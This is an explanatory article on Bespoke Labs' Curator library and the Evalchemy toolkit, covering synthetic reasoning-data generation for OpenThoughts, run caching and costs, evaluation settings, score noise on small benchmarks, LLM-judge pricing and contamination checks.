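# Bespoke Curator and Evalchemy: Alex Dimakis and open tools for synthetic data and model evaluation

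## Who built the tools, and what problem they address

Bespoke Curator and Evalchemy are open-source tools for people who train language models. Curator is a Python library that sends prompts to a language model in bulk and turns the replies into training data. Evalchemy is a toolkit that runs a trained model through standard tests and scores its answers. Bespoke Labs, a company in the San Francisco Bay Area, built Curator. It developed Evalchemy with the DataComp community, a loose group of researchers, mostly at universities, who build public training datasets. The most visible use of both tools was in OpenThoughts, a project in which the same people made public datasets for teaching models to reason step by step.

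Alex Dimakis co-founded Bespoke Labs, which lists him as its chief scientist and as a professor at UC Berkeley. His research covers information theory, coding theory and machine learning. AI Institutes' *People Directory Grid* also lists him as co-director of the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML), in an entry that dates from when he was a full professor at the University of Texas at Austin, where he is now an adjunct. The US National Science Foundation funds IFML, which is based in Austin and includes Berkeley as a member. Its director, Adam Klivans, complained in UT Austin News' *UT Expands Research on AI Accuracy and Reliability* (2025) that machine learning is "often proprietary and hard to use", and committed the institute to open-source development.

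Dimakis started Bespoke Labs in 2024 with Mahesh Sathiamoorthy, who became chief executive. Sathiamoorthy had worked with Dimakis as a doctoral student at the University of Southern California between 2008 and 2013, according to TWIML's *Mahesh Sathiamoorthy*, and then spent about ten years at Google, ending at Google DeepMind. In Bespoke Labs' *About Us*, an early version of the company's website, the founders argued that developers lacked good tools for data curation (choosing, generating and cleaning training data) and promised to "democratize access" to them. The company has since moved on to RL environments, which are simulated workplaces where AI agents practise and are graded. Axios (2026) reported that it had raised $40 million.

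### The loop

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of general text, which is called pre-training. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason or act as an agent. Much of post-training is trial and error with data. Developers generate examples, train a model on them, test the model, then change the examples and repeat. Curator is a tool for generating the examples, and Evalchemy is a tool for testing the model.

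Suppose a team wants a small model to get better at competition mathematics. It asks a stronger model how many divisors of 360 are perfect squares, and the stronger model writes out its working. 360 is 2³ × 3² × 5. A square needs even exponents, so the exponents of 2 and 3 can each be 0 or 2, and the exponent of 5 must be 0. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 divisors, namely 1, 4, 9 and 36. This working is called a reasoning trace. The question, the trace and the final answer make one training example, which counts as synthetic data because a language model wrote part of it. The question may come from a person or a model. OpenThoughts used both kinds of question, and in its experiments on question sources it had a model write a new answer even when a question already had one.

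The next step is supervised fine-tuning, which means further training on questions paired with the answers the model should give. If $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the trace and answer, training adjusts the small model's parameters to reduce

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gives to each token, given everything before it. After one example about 360, very little changes. After many thousands, the model has picked up the habit of factorising first and checking the list at the end. When the target text comes from another model, as here, the procedure is distillation: the stronger model is the teacher and the smaller one the student. The student only needs the teacher's text, never its parameters. But it does need the whole text. A teacher that shows nothing except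 "4" gives it very little to imitate.

Then the team has to find out whether any of this helped. It can't test the student with the question about 360, because the student has already seen the answer. It needs new questions, such as the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. It also needs an evaluation harness, software that gives each model the questions under fixed settings and scores the replies. Without a common harness, the team can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better dataset or from a prompt that happened to work better. Ai2, the research institute behind the OLMo models, introduced a scoring standard in 2024 because developers were scoring the same models on the same benchmarks in different ways, down to the formatting of the prompts.

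Finally it changes the data. It could try another teacher, or ask the same teacher for sixteen different solutions to each question. It could also throw out bad solutions, such as one where the teacher forgets that 1 is a perfect square and answers 3. In *Open Thoughts*, the paper that reports the project's experiments, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tried many ways of filtering answers and found that none gave a significant improvement, even though deleting wrong answers seems like common sense. Unexpected results like this are the reason to measure often.

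How often is clear from the same paper. To build the third OpenThoughts dataset, the team ran more than 1,000 experiments, varying one step of the recipe at a time. Each data strategy produced 31,600 training examples, a size the team chose as cheap enough to repeat and large enough to give a signal. Every dataset went into the same student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Evalchemy then scored the result on eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science, and the strategy with the best average generally went forward to the next step. (For the fine-tuning in the middle, the team used LLaMA-Factory, an existing open-source package by other developers.)

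At that scale, a script that crashes halfway through 31,600 requests wastes money, and a test that gives a different score on every run can lead the project to pursue the wrong recipe. In Bespoke Labs' *Measuring Reasoning with Evalchemy*, the developers called evaluation the feedback signal of the loop and said they built the tool because that signal had to be "reliable, repeatable, easy to use and fast".

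### From Evalchemy to OpenThoughts

The DataComp community was already working this way before Bespoke Labs had a product. Its DataComp-LM release applied the idea to pre-training. On his former Austin homepage, *Alexandros G. Dimakis*, Dimakis announced it as the largest public dataset for training language models, together with training code, 53 evaluations and models of up to seven billion parameters. Evalchemy applied the same approach to post-training. The citation file in its public code repository, mlfoundations' *Evalchemy*, gives its release date as 28 November 2024. The developers built it on the LM Evaluation Harness, an older and widely used program from the research group EleutherAI. Curator followed on 15 January 2025, according to the news list in Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke Curator* (2025).

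Neither tool was originally built for reasoning models. The tests that Evalchemy's developers timed and priced included general ones of chat, knowledge and short programming tasks, and Curator's introductory examples sort product reviews and write poems. The release of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, later that January gave both tools their main use. Users could see R1's long reasoning traces, and DeepSeek published smaller models distilled from it that were strong for their size. Other models also had visible traces (Guha and colleagues mention Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ), but R1 made it possible to copy them cheaply. In Bespoke Labs' *Launching the Open Thoughts Project*, the organisers wrote that a few hundred thousand demonstrations were enough to improve a model's reasoning substantially, and that a model could now produce them at low cost. They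 complained that the datasets behind the successful distillations, and the methods for producing those datasets, remained closed.

Bespoke Labs made the first attempt within days, announcing Bespoke-Stratos-17k, a dataset of about 17,000 examples, on 22 January 2025. It drew on the same question sources as Sky-T1, an earlier open reasoning project, but used R1 as the teacher. OpenThoughts launched on 28 January with 114,000 examples, 89,000 of them in mathematics, and a first model, OpenThinker-7B. At almost the same time, the developers added reasoning benchmarks to Evalchemy that could be used to evaluate the new model.

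The later releases mostly increased the project's scale. A larger model, OpenThinker-32B, came out on 12 February. On 3 April the project released OpenThoughts2-1M, with about a million examples, along with two new models. OpenThoughts3-1.2M, which came out of the thousand-odd experiments, followed later in 2025. In December 2025 Bespoke Labs announced OpenThoughts-Agents, which applies the same approach to data for training agents, again using Curator to curate it. The reasoning work appeared as *OpenThoughts* (2026) at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

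### Who did what

Many people besides Dimakis appear to have worked on these tools. The citation Bespoke Labs requests for Curator lists seven authors: Ryan Marten and Trung Vu, marked as equal contributors, followed by Charlie Cheng-Jie Ji, Kartik Sharma, Shreyas Pimpalgaonkar, Dimakis and Sathiamoorthy. The company's early website lists Marten, Vu, Sharma and Pimpalgaonkar as founding engineers, and Ji under UC Berkeley.

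Evalchemy has a much longer author list. The original citation file has 26 authors. The June 2025 citation has 46, starting with Negin Raoof of UC Berkeley and Etash Guha, then at Stanford and the University of Washington, and Dimakis is next to last. The repository's activity log is probably a better guide to who wrote the code. In the copy preserved on mlfoundations' page, contributors had proposed 163 sets of changes, and four people accounted for 99 of them: Raoof, Sedrick Keh, Marten and Jean Mercat. Dimakis is not among the fifteen most active contributors. Counting proposals is crude, since a proposal can be anything from a corrected typo to a whole new benchmark, but the count fits the rest of the evidence.

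The contributions list in the OpenThoughts paper, which has 50 authors, is the clearest record of who built the tools. It names nine people for Curator and 19 for Evalchemy. Marten, Mercat, Marianna Nezhurina and Georgios Smyrnis are listed for both, and Sathiamoorthy is listed for Curator. Dimakis is listed for neither, but he appears under writing, advising and project coordination, the last of which he shares with Guha, Marten and Ludwig Schmidt of Stanford. He and Schmidt are also the paper's last two authors, the usual place for the senior researchers who lead a project. Curator's own citation, however, does name Dimakis as an author. Most likely he helped direct the work and others did the programming, as in most university laboratories.

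The lists also show that the company and the academic project overlap closely. Marten was a founding engineer at Bespoke Labs, one of Curator's two lead authors, a frequent contributor to Evalchemy and a coordinator of OpenThoughts. The paper lists Dimakis under both Bespoke Labs and UC Berkeley. So when the company praises its tools by pointing to OpenThoughts, it is citing work that its own staff helped to run. Bespoke Labs also sponsored OpenThoughts, along with IFML, the Toyota Research Institute, a German supercomputing centre and others.

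### Open weights, open data, open tooling

"Open" has several meanings in this field, and the argument for tools like Curator depends on distinguishing them. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. DeepSeek-R1 has open weights under a permissive licence, and Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, described it at the time as arguably the most important model. An outsider with the weights can ask the model the question about 360, read its working, or train it further, but can't tell from the weights which questions it was trained on.

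Open data means the training examples are also public. Someone who downloads OpenThoughts-114k can check whether it contains a question about square divisors, read the solution the student model had to imitate, and delete or replace it. This isn't possible with DeepSeek's distilled models. The comparison tables in Open Thoughts' *Curating the best open reasoning datasets* (2025), the project's guide to its code, list the data as open for the OpenThinker models but not for DeepSeek's.

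Open tooling also makes public the software that generated the data and tested the model. A published dataset is fixed, but with the code that generated it, another team can produce ten thousand new questions on number theory or contract law and have a different teacher model answer them. With the evaluation code, the team can check the published scores and measure its own model in the same way. Open Thoughts called its project "fully open-source" in a guide, saying that the weights, the datasets and the code for generation, training and evaluation were all public. However, another part of the guide, as it stood in April 2025, still listed the training and evaluation code as "coming soon".

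Even so, each of these labels covers less than it suggests. For the OpenThinker models, only the fine-tuning data is open. They started from Qwen2.5, which has open weights, but Alibaba has not published the text it trained on. (DataComp-LM, also from the DataComp community, did publish the pre-training data for its models.) Open tools can also depend on closed services. The OpenThoughts3 recipe uses GPT-4o-mini, a proprietary OpenAI model, to judge which programming questions are hard enough to keep. Anyone can read and run that code, but running it exactly as published requires paying OpenAI and works only while OpenAI keeps the model available.

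## How Bespoke Curator generates data

Bespoke Labs presents Curator as a tool for "bulk inference", which means running a model over a large dataset, and notes beside the first example that the input could have a million rows. Curator's design follows from the needs of such large jobs. A script that collects 114,000 replies has to send many requests at once without exceeding the provider's limits, and recover if it crashes halfway through. The team running it can't read every reply and ask again when one is bad, as a chatbot user can, so it needs another way to remove bad rows. It can lose a few, since 113,900 examples are about as useful as 114,000. Often the replies from one round of requests also become the input for the next.

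### Prompt and parse

A user writes each stage of the work as a short Python class with two methods. The `prompt` method takes one row of the input dataset and returns the text to send to the model. The `parse` method takes the same row together with the model's reply, and returns the rows that go into the output dataset. For questions like the one about the divisors of 360, the class might look like this:

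```python
class Solution(BaseModel):
    working: str
    answer: int

class Solver(curator.LLM):
    response_format = Solution

    def prompt(self, row):
        return "Solve this and show your working: " + row["question"]

    def parse(self, row, reply):
        if reply.answer < 0 or reply.answer > 999:
            return []
        return [{"question": row["question"],
                 "working": reply.working,
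                 "answer": reply.answer}]
```

`Solution` is a schema written with Pydantic, a Python library that checks the form of data. It lists the fields that every reply must have, here some text and a whole number. This is called structured output, and it means the user doesn't have to extract the answer from prose. The schema controls only the form of a reply, so an incorrect answer of 3 fits it as well as the correct answer of 4. Many small models don't support structured output, so in a tutorial on restaurant reviews, Bespoke Labs describes the format it wants in the prompt and extracts the answer from the reply.

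Because `parse` returns a list, one row can become several rows or none. The class above returns an empty list when the answer falls outside the AIME range of 0 to 999, which drops the row.

The output of one class can be the input of another. In the example that introduces this feature, the first class prompts a model for three topics related to mathematics, and the second prompts for two poems about each. But the second class's schema holds only one poem, and the printed result shows three poems rather than six. The fuller documentation uses a schema with a list of poems, and each topic produces two rows.

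The number of requests in a chain grows quickly with each step. Another tutorial has a model generate three subjects, then three narrower subjects within each, then three question-and-answer pairs for each narrower subject. That takes 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 requests and produces 27 pairs. Mistakes in early steps carry through to later ones, so if two of the three original subjects are nearly the same, about a third of the pairs will be redundant.

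### A 19-hour run

Once the class exists, the user passes in a dataset and Curator sends the requests in parallel. Providers reject traffic above a certain rate, so the user can cap both requests and tokens per minute. For DeepSeek's own service, Bespoke Labs suggests 100 requests a minute. At that rate, a job the size of OpenThoughts-114k, with one answer per question, takes 19 hours. If the script sent one request at a time and each reply took a minute, the same job would take 79 days. When Curator connects through LiteLLM, a library that gives access to many providers, the default cap is only 10 requests a minute, so the job would take nearly eight days unless the user raised the cap.

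The 19-hour estimate also holds only if every request succeeds. Bespoke Labs warns that DeepSeek's service returns empty replies when it is busy, and retries count towards the cap. If one request in five fails, independently of the others, the job needs about 142,000 requests and nearly 24 hours. Curator retries a failed request up to three times by default, but the DeepSeek example raises this to 50. If half of all requests fail, three retries still leave one question in sixteen unanswered, or about 7,100, while 50 retries leave practically none.

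If a question still fails after all its retries, Curator by default finishes the run without it and records the failure in a file. This is sensible for a large dataset, but the missing rows may not be a random sample. Curator counts a reply as failed if it hits the length limit, and hard questions tend to get long replies. A team building a reasoning dataset this way should check whether it has lost its hardest questions.

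If the script crashes at hour 18, with 108,000 questions answered and 6,000 left, the user can run it again and finish in about an hour, because Curator saves replies to the user's disk as it runs. Without the saved replies, the job would start over and take another 19 hours, or 37 in total, and the user would pay twice for 108,000 answers. Bespoke Labs lists a price of $5 per million output tokens for R1 on kluster.ai, a hosting company. If an answer averages 5,000 tokens, repeating those answers would cost $2,700.

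Curator computes a fingerprint for each run so that it can recognise a repeated one. According to Bespoke Labs' *Automatic recovery and caching*, the fingerprint depends on the input dataset, the `prompt` method, the model and its generation settings, the schema, and whether the run uses batch mode. Changing any of these creates a new run with an empty cache. Adding one question to the 114,000 would therefore mean generating every reply again, so running the new question separately is much cheaper. The `parse` method is not on the list, which suggests that a user can correct a mistake there without paying for new replies.

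When a user runs the same prompt again, Curator returns the cached reply instead of sampling a new one. A team that wants sixteen different solutions to each question can turn the cache off and run the script sixteen times, or list each question sixteen times in the input, since Curator makes a request for each row.

### Cheaper requests and other models

Several providers charge about half price for requests that can wait. A user who submits these requests by hand has to write the prompts to a file, split the file if it exceeds the provider's limit, upload the parts and keep checking for results. Curator does all of this when the user sets `batch=True`. One example sends 3,000 prompts in three batches of 1,000. Bespoke Labs lists support for the batch services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Gemini, Mistral and Azure OpenAI.

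The savings depend on the provider and on how long the user can wait. kluster.ai cuts its 5-dollar price for R1 to 3.50 if the user can wait 24 hours and to 2.50 for a 72-hour wait. At these three prices, the 570 million tokens produced by the 19-hour job would cost 2,850, 1,995 or 1,425 dollars, not counting the short questions. It makes sense to decide on batch mode before starting, because switching to it halfway counts as a new run and loses the saved replies.

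The same class also works with different models. The user changes the model's name and, where necessary, the backend, which is the software that passes requests to the model. LiteLLM connects to commercial providers, vLLM runs open-weights models on the user's own graphics processors, and Ollama makes it easy to run smaller ones on a personal computer. In one tutorial, Bespoke Labs generates training data for free with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Ollama. Switching models can also require changing other settings. With a local vLLM model, for example, Curator limits each reply to 4,096 tokens by default, which is too short for many reasoning traces. Evalchemy can also use Curator as one of its backends.

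A later addition connects Curator to Tinker, a hosted fine-tuning service from Thinking Machines Lab, so that one script can generate a dataset and train a model on it. The example trains Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

### Checking the rows

None of this ensures that the data is good, but Curator can help with one kind of check. Since February 2025, it has been able to run programs that a model wrote. For example, a user could ask a model for a program that lists the square divisors of 360, run it, and keep the row only if the program prints four numbers. The user still has to write that test, since a program can run without errors and print the wrong thing. By default, the programs run directly on the user's computer, which Bespoke Labs calls the least safe option. Docker, one of the three alternatives,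 runs them in an isolated container.

Most other checks depend on the user's own `parse` method, and one official tutorial shows how that can go wrong. In it, a model invents a product for each of 100 imaginary customers. If a reply is in the wrong format, `parse` replaces it with a stock description of Apple AirPods Pro. That description would enter the training data without any error message, even if the customer were a political analyst who studies El Salvador.

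The tutorial on restaurant reviews trains an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on labels from GPT-4o, and the model's accuracy rises from 82.7% to 91.8%. But GPT-4o also labeled the test set, so the score measures how often the Llama model matches GPT-4o's labels, including any that are wrong. That is fine for a team that only wants a cheaper copy of GPT-4o, but it doesn't show how accurately either model labels reviews.

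Bespoke Labs lists verifiers (models or programs that filter the output) and indicators of diversity and quality as planned features in its getting-started guide. Its newer overview of Curator's features includes neither. Curator does have a ready-made component for getting more varied answers. For quality, the main aid is the Curator Viewer, a web page that shows the rows as they arrive, where a user who read a few dozen rows would probably notice the AirPods.

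Curator's current viewer uploads data to a hosted site, where anyone with the link can see a dataset unless the user connects it to an account. An earlier version ran on the user's own machine, but the company decided to retire it. The viewer is off by default. Curator also sends the company telemetry, which Bespoke Labs describes as minimal, anonymised usage data, unless the user opts out. A team with medical or legal records would want to check both settings before its first run.

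### Other libraries

Other open-source libraries offer much of this. The best known is distilabel, from the company Argilla, whose public code repository is a year older than Curator's. Argilla's *Quickstart* describes a pipeline of steps linked in a directed acyclic graph, a flow chart without loops. The library also supports structured output, LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. According to Argilla's *Pipeline cache*, distilabel saves the output of every step, so a stopped pipeline can resume and a user can add a step at the end without repeating the earlier ones.

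The main difference is that distilabel has more ready-made components. It includes methods from research papers for generating text and for having another model judge it, as well as tools for finding duplicates and sending data to human reviewers. Its developers report that they improved a model by using AI feedback to discard half of an existing dataset, according to the project description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A Curator user can build the same kind of filter by adding a second class that grades the output of the first, but has to write the grading prompt and choose the cut-off. Curator is easier to learn for someone who already knows what data they want and mostly needs the requests to go through.

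NVIDIA's *NeMo Data Designer* gives the user more control over the mix of data than Curator does. The user defines a dataset column by column. In the introductory example, one column contains a language picked at random from a list of five, and the next contains a model-generated greeting in that language. In Curator's poem example, the model chooses the topics and may keep returning to the same few.

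CuratorKIT, a newer library with a confusingly similar name, puts more weight on quality control. *CuratorKIT* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks each sample, keeps every rejected one and records why it failed. It treats a row that disappears without a reason as a bug, whereas in Curator, returning an empty list from `parse` is a normal way to drop a row. The paper's introduction discusses distilabel and NeMo Data Designer as existing tools, but not Bespoke Curator.

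### Adoption

The best evidence that Curator works is the datasets its developers have made with it. The first major one was Bespoke-Stratos-17k. Bespoke Labs trained a 32-billion-parameter model on it, and reports that the model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on math and code benchmarks. It also came close to DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size, with 47 times fewer examples. That result is due more to the reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1 than to the software that collected them. But Curator is meant to make this kind of work fast, and the team had the dataset ready within days of R1's release.

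In February 2025 Bespoke Labs announced that it had also used Curator to create s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 questions with R1's reasoning. The s1 project, a separate effort to train reasoning models with very little data, published it. Curator's output was therefore useful outside OpenThoughts, although the company's wording suggests that Bespoke Labs generated the data itself.

In April 2025, Bespoke Labs started a Reasoning Datasets Competition with Hugging Face, which hosts most open datasets, and Together.ai, a hosting company. It offered $5,000 in prizes and counted 150 participants and 70 datasets in 25 domains, including finance, medicine and gaming. The winners' announcement doesn't include how many participants used Curator, so the competition is better evidence of interest in reasoning data than in the library.

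Star counts suggest that Curator has a modest following on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, where users can star a project to bookmark it. RepositoryStats' *bespokelabsai / curator* showed 924 stars in early March 2025, with 38 added in a week. Ecosyste.ms recorded 1,593 on 3 January 2026, an average gain of only about 15 a week over the ten months between. A later, undated count in beam's *bespokelabsai/curator* has about 1,700 stars and 23 contributors, and rates the project as "stalling" because the code had last changed two months earlier. distilabel had 2,625 stars in April 2025, but its original authors have since moved on and volunteers maintain it, according to a notice that Ecosyste.ms reproduces.

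GitHub stars don't prove much, since giving one takes a single click and some projects buy them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) identified 18,617 repositories with fake-star campaigns, though this isn't evidence against Curator. Download counts aren't much better. PyPI, the index from which users install Curator, doesn't display them, partly because a heavily downloaded project isn't necessarily a good one, as its maintainers explain in *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. Releases have also slowed. Version 0.1.20 came out on 28 February 2025, four months after the repository opened. Version 0.1.27 dates from December 2025 or later, since its published description mentions the launch of OpenThoughts-Agents that month.

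Few public examples come from users outside the founding group. Bespoke Labs links to one in its documentation, a demonstration set of vegan recipes that the Hugging Face user davanstrien posted. Companies that use Curator on private data would not produce public examples, so the number of outside users could be much higher.

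## How Evalchemy tests models

After training a student model on a new dataset, a team still has to test the model, and many benchmarks come with their own software. *JURY-RL* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, used five separate codebases for its results: one for most of the mathematics tests, another for the AMC competition, two for code, and one for general knowledge and instruction following. Each codebase must be installed separately and has its own way of prompting the model and finding the answer in the reply. Evalchemy lets users run benchmarks like these with a single command.

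### One installation, one command

EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness already loads models and runs many standard tests. Evalchemy's developers added benchmarks that other researchers had released as stand-alone programs, such as MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench for chat, and later the main reasoning tests. These programs can be hard to install together. The stand-alone WildBench program, for example, requires exactly version 0.4.2 of Mistral's client library, so it can't share an installation with software that needs a newer one.

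With Evalchemy installed, a user can run three reasoning benchmarks like this:

```
python -m eval.eval \
  --model vllm \
  --tasks AIME24,MATH500,GPQADiamond \
  --model_args "pretrained=open-thoughts/OpenThinker-7B" \
  --batch_size 16 \
  --output_path logs
```

AIME24 is the 30-question competition described earlier, MATH500 has 500 mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. If a user replaces `vllm` with `curator` and names a commercial model, Curator sends the same questions to a provider such as Google, so a team can test a proprietary model and its own student model with the same scoring code.

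Setup takes slightly more than the advertised single step. The mlfoundations guide lists two install commands, and users on some computing clusters have to edit a file path first. ZeroEval, one of the added suites, also requires permission to download a private dataset.

Evalchemy can also split a benchmark across several graphics processors (GPUs). It loads a full copy of the model on each GPU and gives each copy a share of the questions. With eight GPUs, each copy answers 62 or 63 of the 500 problems in MATH500, and a central coordinator combines the scores. A model too big for one GPU has to be spread over several. The developers set up the multi-machine version for the clusters they use, so other teams have to adapt it. In the developers' tests on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 7 minutes to finish MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 1 hour 44 minutes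 to finish ZeroEval.

### Two functions and a log

To add a benchmark, a developer writes a Python file with two functions. The first, `eval_instruct(model)`, turns the questions into prompts, sends them to the model and returns the replies. The second, `evaluate(results)`, takes those replies and returns the scores. For AIME, `evaluate` would find the final number in each reply and compare it with the correct answer.

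Finding the final number can be hard because a model may write the same answer as a fraction, a decimal or a formula. Guha and colleagues trained two models on differently filtered versions of OpenThoughts-114k and scored both on MATH500 with two answer extractors. The models scored 84.4 and 55.0 with the default extractor. They scored 89.0 and 82.2 with Math-Verify, a tool from Hugging Face, so most of the original 29-point gap came from the extractor rather than the filtering.

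Each run also writes a log containing the random seeds, the exact versions of the model and of Evalchemy's code, the GPU and driver details, and the name of any model used as a judge. The log also includes the chat template, the markers that separate the user's question from the model's reply. If a score drops by three points between March and June, the team can compare the two logs to see whether anything other than the model changed.

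### The same model at 55.9 and 23.2

Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, has a switch in its system prompt, the instruction that comes before the user's question. Guha and colleagues used Evalchemy to test the model under three settings and compared the results with any figures NVIDIA had published.

| Setting | GPQA Diamond | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 55.9 | 89.0 | 61.3 |
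| Reasoning off | 34.7 | 48.8 | 4.0 |
| No system prompt | 23.2 | 88.8 | 70.0 |
| NVIDIA's figure, reasoning on | 54.1 | 95.4 | – |

Without a system prompt, the model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the four-option science questions, but it did better on AIME than it had with the prompt. It could clearly still reason, so its science answers were most likely in a format the scorer couldn't read. The standard setting was no system prompt when Bespoke Labs announced Evalchemy's reasoning benchmarks in January 2025, and using the same settings for every model would have been very unfair to this one.

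The team's score was within two points of NVIDIA's on GPQA Diamond but 6.4 points lower on MATH500. The extractor may account for some of the MATH500 gap, since switching to Math-Verify raised OpenThinker-7B's score on that benchmark by 4.6 points.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has an even larger discrepancy on GPQA Diamond. Guha and colleagues give it a score of 33.2, while Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured 54.7 in *Evaluation is All You Need*. The two groups' AIME 2024 scores for the model were close, at 51.3 and 54.4. In their GPQA run, Zhu and colleagues always put the correct answer first. They found that models did best this way, and that moving the answer or reordering the options usually changed scores by more than 5 points. The placement may therefore explain part of the gap. The discrepancy matters because the OpenThoughts paper advertises a 20.5-point lead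 over this model on GPQA Diamond, and some of that lead could come from the test setup.

Smaller choices also affect scores. Zhu and colleagues found that scores varied by up to 3.9 points between public copies of the AIME questions that treat diagrams differently. Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points.

### Thirty questions

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard error of a single run is then

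$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 0.091,$$

or about 9 points. Averaging five runs divides this by $\sqrt{5}$ and gives about 4 points, and ten runs give about 3. Even with ten runs each, two such models would need to differ by about 8 points before a team could be reasonably confident that the difference was real.

Real exams mix easy and hard questions, and there repetition helps less. If $p_i$ is the model's chance of solving question $i$, and the $n$ questions are a random sample of all the questions the examiners might have set, the standard error after $k$ runs is

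$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}{k}\right)}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term, which is the noise from the model answering differently each time. The first term comes from having only 30 questions. All three models in this table have an expected score of 50%:

| Chance of solving each question | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
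| 50% on every question | 9.1 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% on half, 10% on the rest | 9.1 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 100% on half, 0% on the rest | 9.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

The third model gets the same score every time, so a team that looked only at the spread between runs would estimate the error in that score as zero. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how good a model is at competition mathematics in general. It is less of a problem when the team compares two students on the same questions, because a lucky selection of questions tends to help both.

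Evalchemy originally averaged five runs with different seeds for AIME 2024. Guha and colleagues later used ten runs for the short mathematics competitions, six for LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems), three for most other benchmarks, and one for MATH500. Averaging did not remove all the noise. Their paper gives OpenThinker-7B two different scores on AIME 2024, 29.3 and 31.3. If both are ten-run averages, they differ by 6 correct answers out of 300, which could easily happen by chance.

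In *Improved logging to support lm-eval>=0.4.8*, hjenryin (2026), an outside GitHub user, tested OpenThinker-7B twice with newer versions of the underlying software and got scores of 30.0 and 33.67, close to the official 31.3. On GPQA Diamond, both runs matched the official 42.4. This is good evidence that outsiders can reproduce an Evalchemy score, at least for a model that its developers tested with the same tool.

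The team chose between datasets using an average over eight benchmarks, which often had a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.6 points. Some decisions were still close. For example, the two best sources of programming questions averaged 38.8 and 38.4, with standard errors of 0.4 and 0.3. Those errors also leave out some of the randomness in training, since a second student model trained on the same data would differ slightly.

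### Paying for a judge

AIME answers are whole numbers, but a test like WildBench asks for essays, plans and advice, so a language model has to grade the replies. Such an LLM judge can cost more than many teams would expect. For one evaluation of the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, mlfoundations list these prices:

| Benchmark | Default judge | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | $30.00 | $0.43 |
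| AlpacaEval | $9.40 | $0.14 |
| MT-Bench | $6.40 | $0.05 |
| MixEval | $3.36 | $0.76 |

All four cost $49.16 with the default judges and $1.38 with GPT-4o-mini. Running them after each of 1,000 experiments would cost about $49,000 or $1,400, respectively.

The cheaper judge is fine for comparing student models, provided that it grades all of them. Its scores can't be compared with published scores from the default judge. One judge may penalize factual errors heavily while another gives more weight to length and tone, so a 7 from the first doesn't mean the same as a 7 from the second. A fixed conversion wouldn't work either, because the difference between the judges depends on the answers. A model that writes long, slightly inaccurate replies might lose two points with one judge and none with the other.

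### Keeping test questions out of the training data

A student model can also score well because its training data included the test questions or close copies of them. This is called contamination, and scoring code cannot correct for it. The OpenThoughts team discarded any example that failed either of two checks before training began.

The first check looks for a run of 13 consecutive tokens that also occurs in a test question. The second measures the similarity of the two texts as

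$$100 \times \frac{\text{length of longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer text}},$$

where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A result of 75 or more counts as contamination. The checks catch different things. If someone pastes a 200-character test question into a 1,000-character prompt, the similarity may be only about 20, but the 13-token check finds the copy. If someone changes every tenth word, no run of 13 tokens survives, but the similarity can stay above 75.

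To set the thresholds, the team planted 3,092 contaminated questions among 3,000 clean ones. Some were exact copies, while in others the team had added surrounding text, swapped in synonyms or changed the formatting. The final version missed 12 of the planted questions and threw out 1.4% of the clean ones, or about 42.

The 12 misses don't cover every kind of copy. For example, "Count the square numbers that divide 360" is the same problem as "How many divisors of 360 are perfect squares?", but it would pass both checks. The team could also clean only its own data, not Alibaba's unpublished pre-training data for Qwen2.5. The AIME 2024 questions were public before that model came out. The team kept four benchmarks out of its experiments until the end. Two of them, AIME 2025 and a February 2025 competition called HMMT, are newer than Qwen2.5.

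### Missing settings in 2026

Few published scores come with a log like Evalchemy's. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collects results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks from leaderboards, papers and harness logs. In 98% of the rows, the platform that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown. Temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, is present in 23% of rows on average, with each of the 31 source formats weighted equally. These figures partly reflect where the data came from, since a leaderboard may omit settings that the original testers recorded, but the leaderboard's readers still can't see those settings.

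EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a related project, similarly found that 78% of reported results left out at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Output length and the settings for generating replies were missing most often. The project counted results as diverging in 21% of cases where more than one party had reported on a model.

The differences can be large. The best-known example is LLaMA 65B, an early open-weights model from Meta, which scored 63.7 on MMLU with one harness and 48.8 with another. Differences of up to 20 points on nominally identical tests are not uncommon, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. Batzner and colleagues also reran three models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, Stanford's harness, and compared each answer with the official record. Most matched, but on one benchmark the official record for one model contained only empty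 replies, each scored as zero. In the rerun, the same model answered, though badly.

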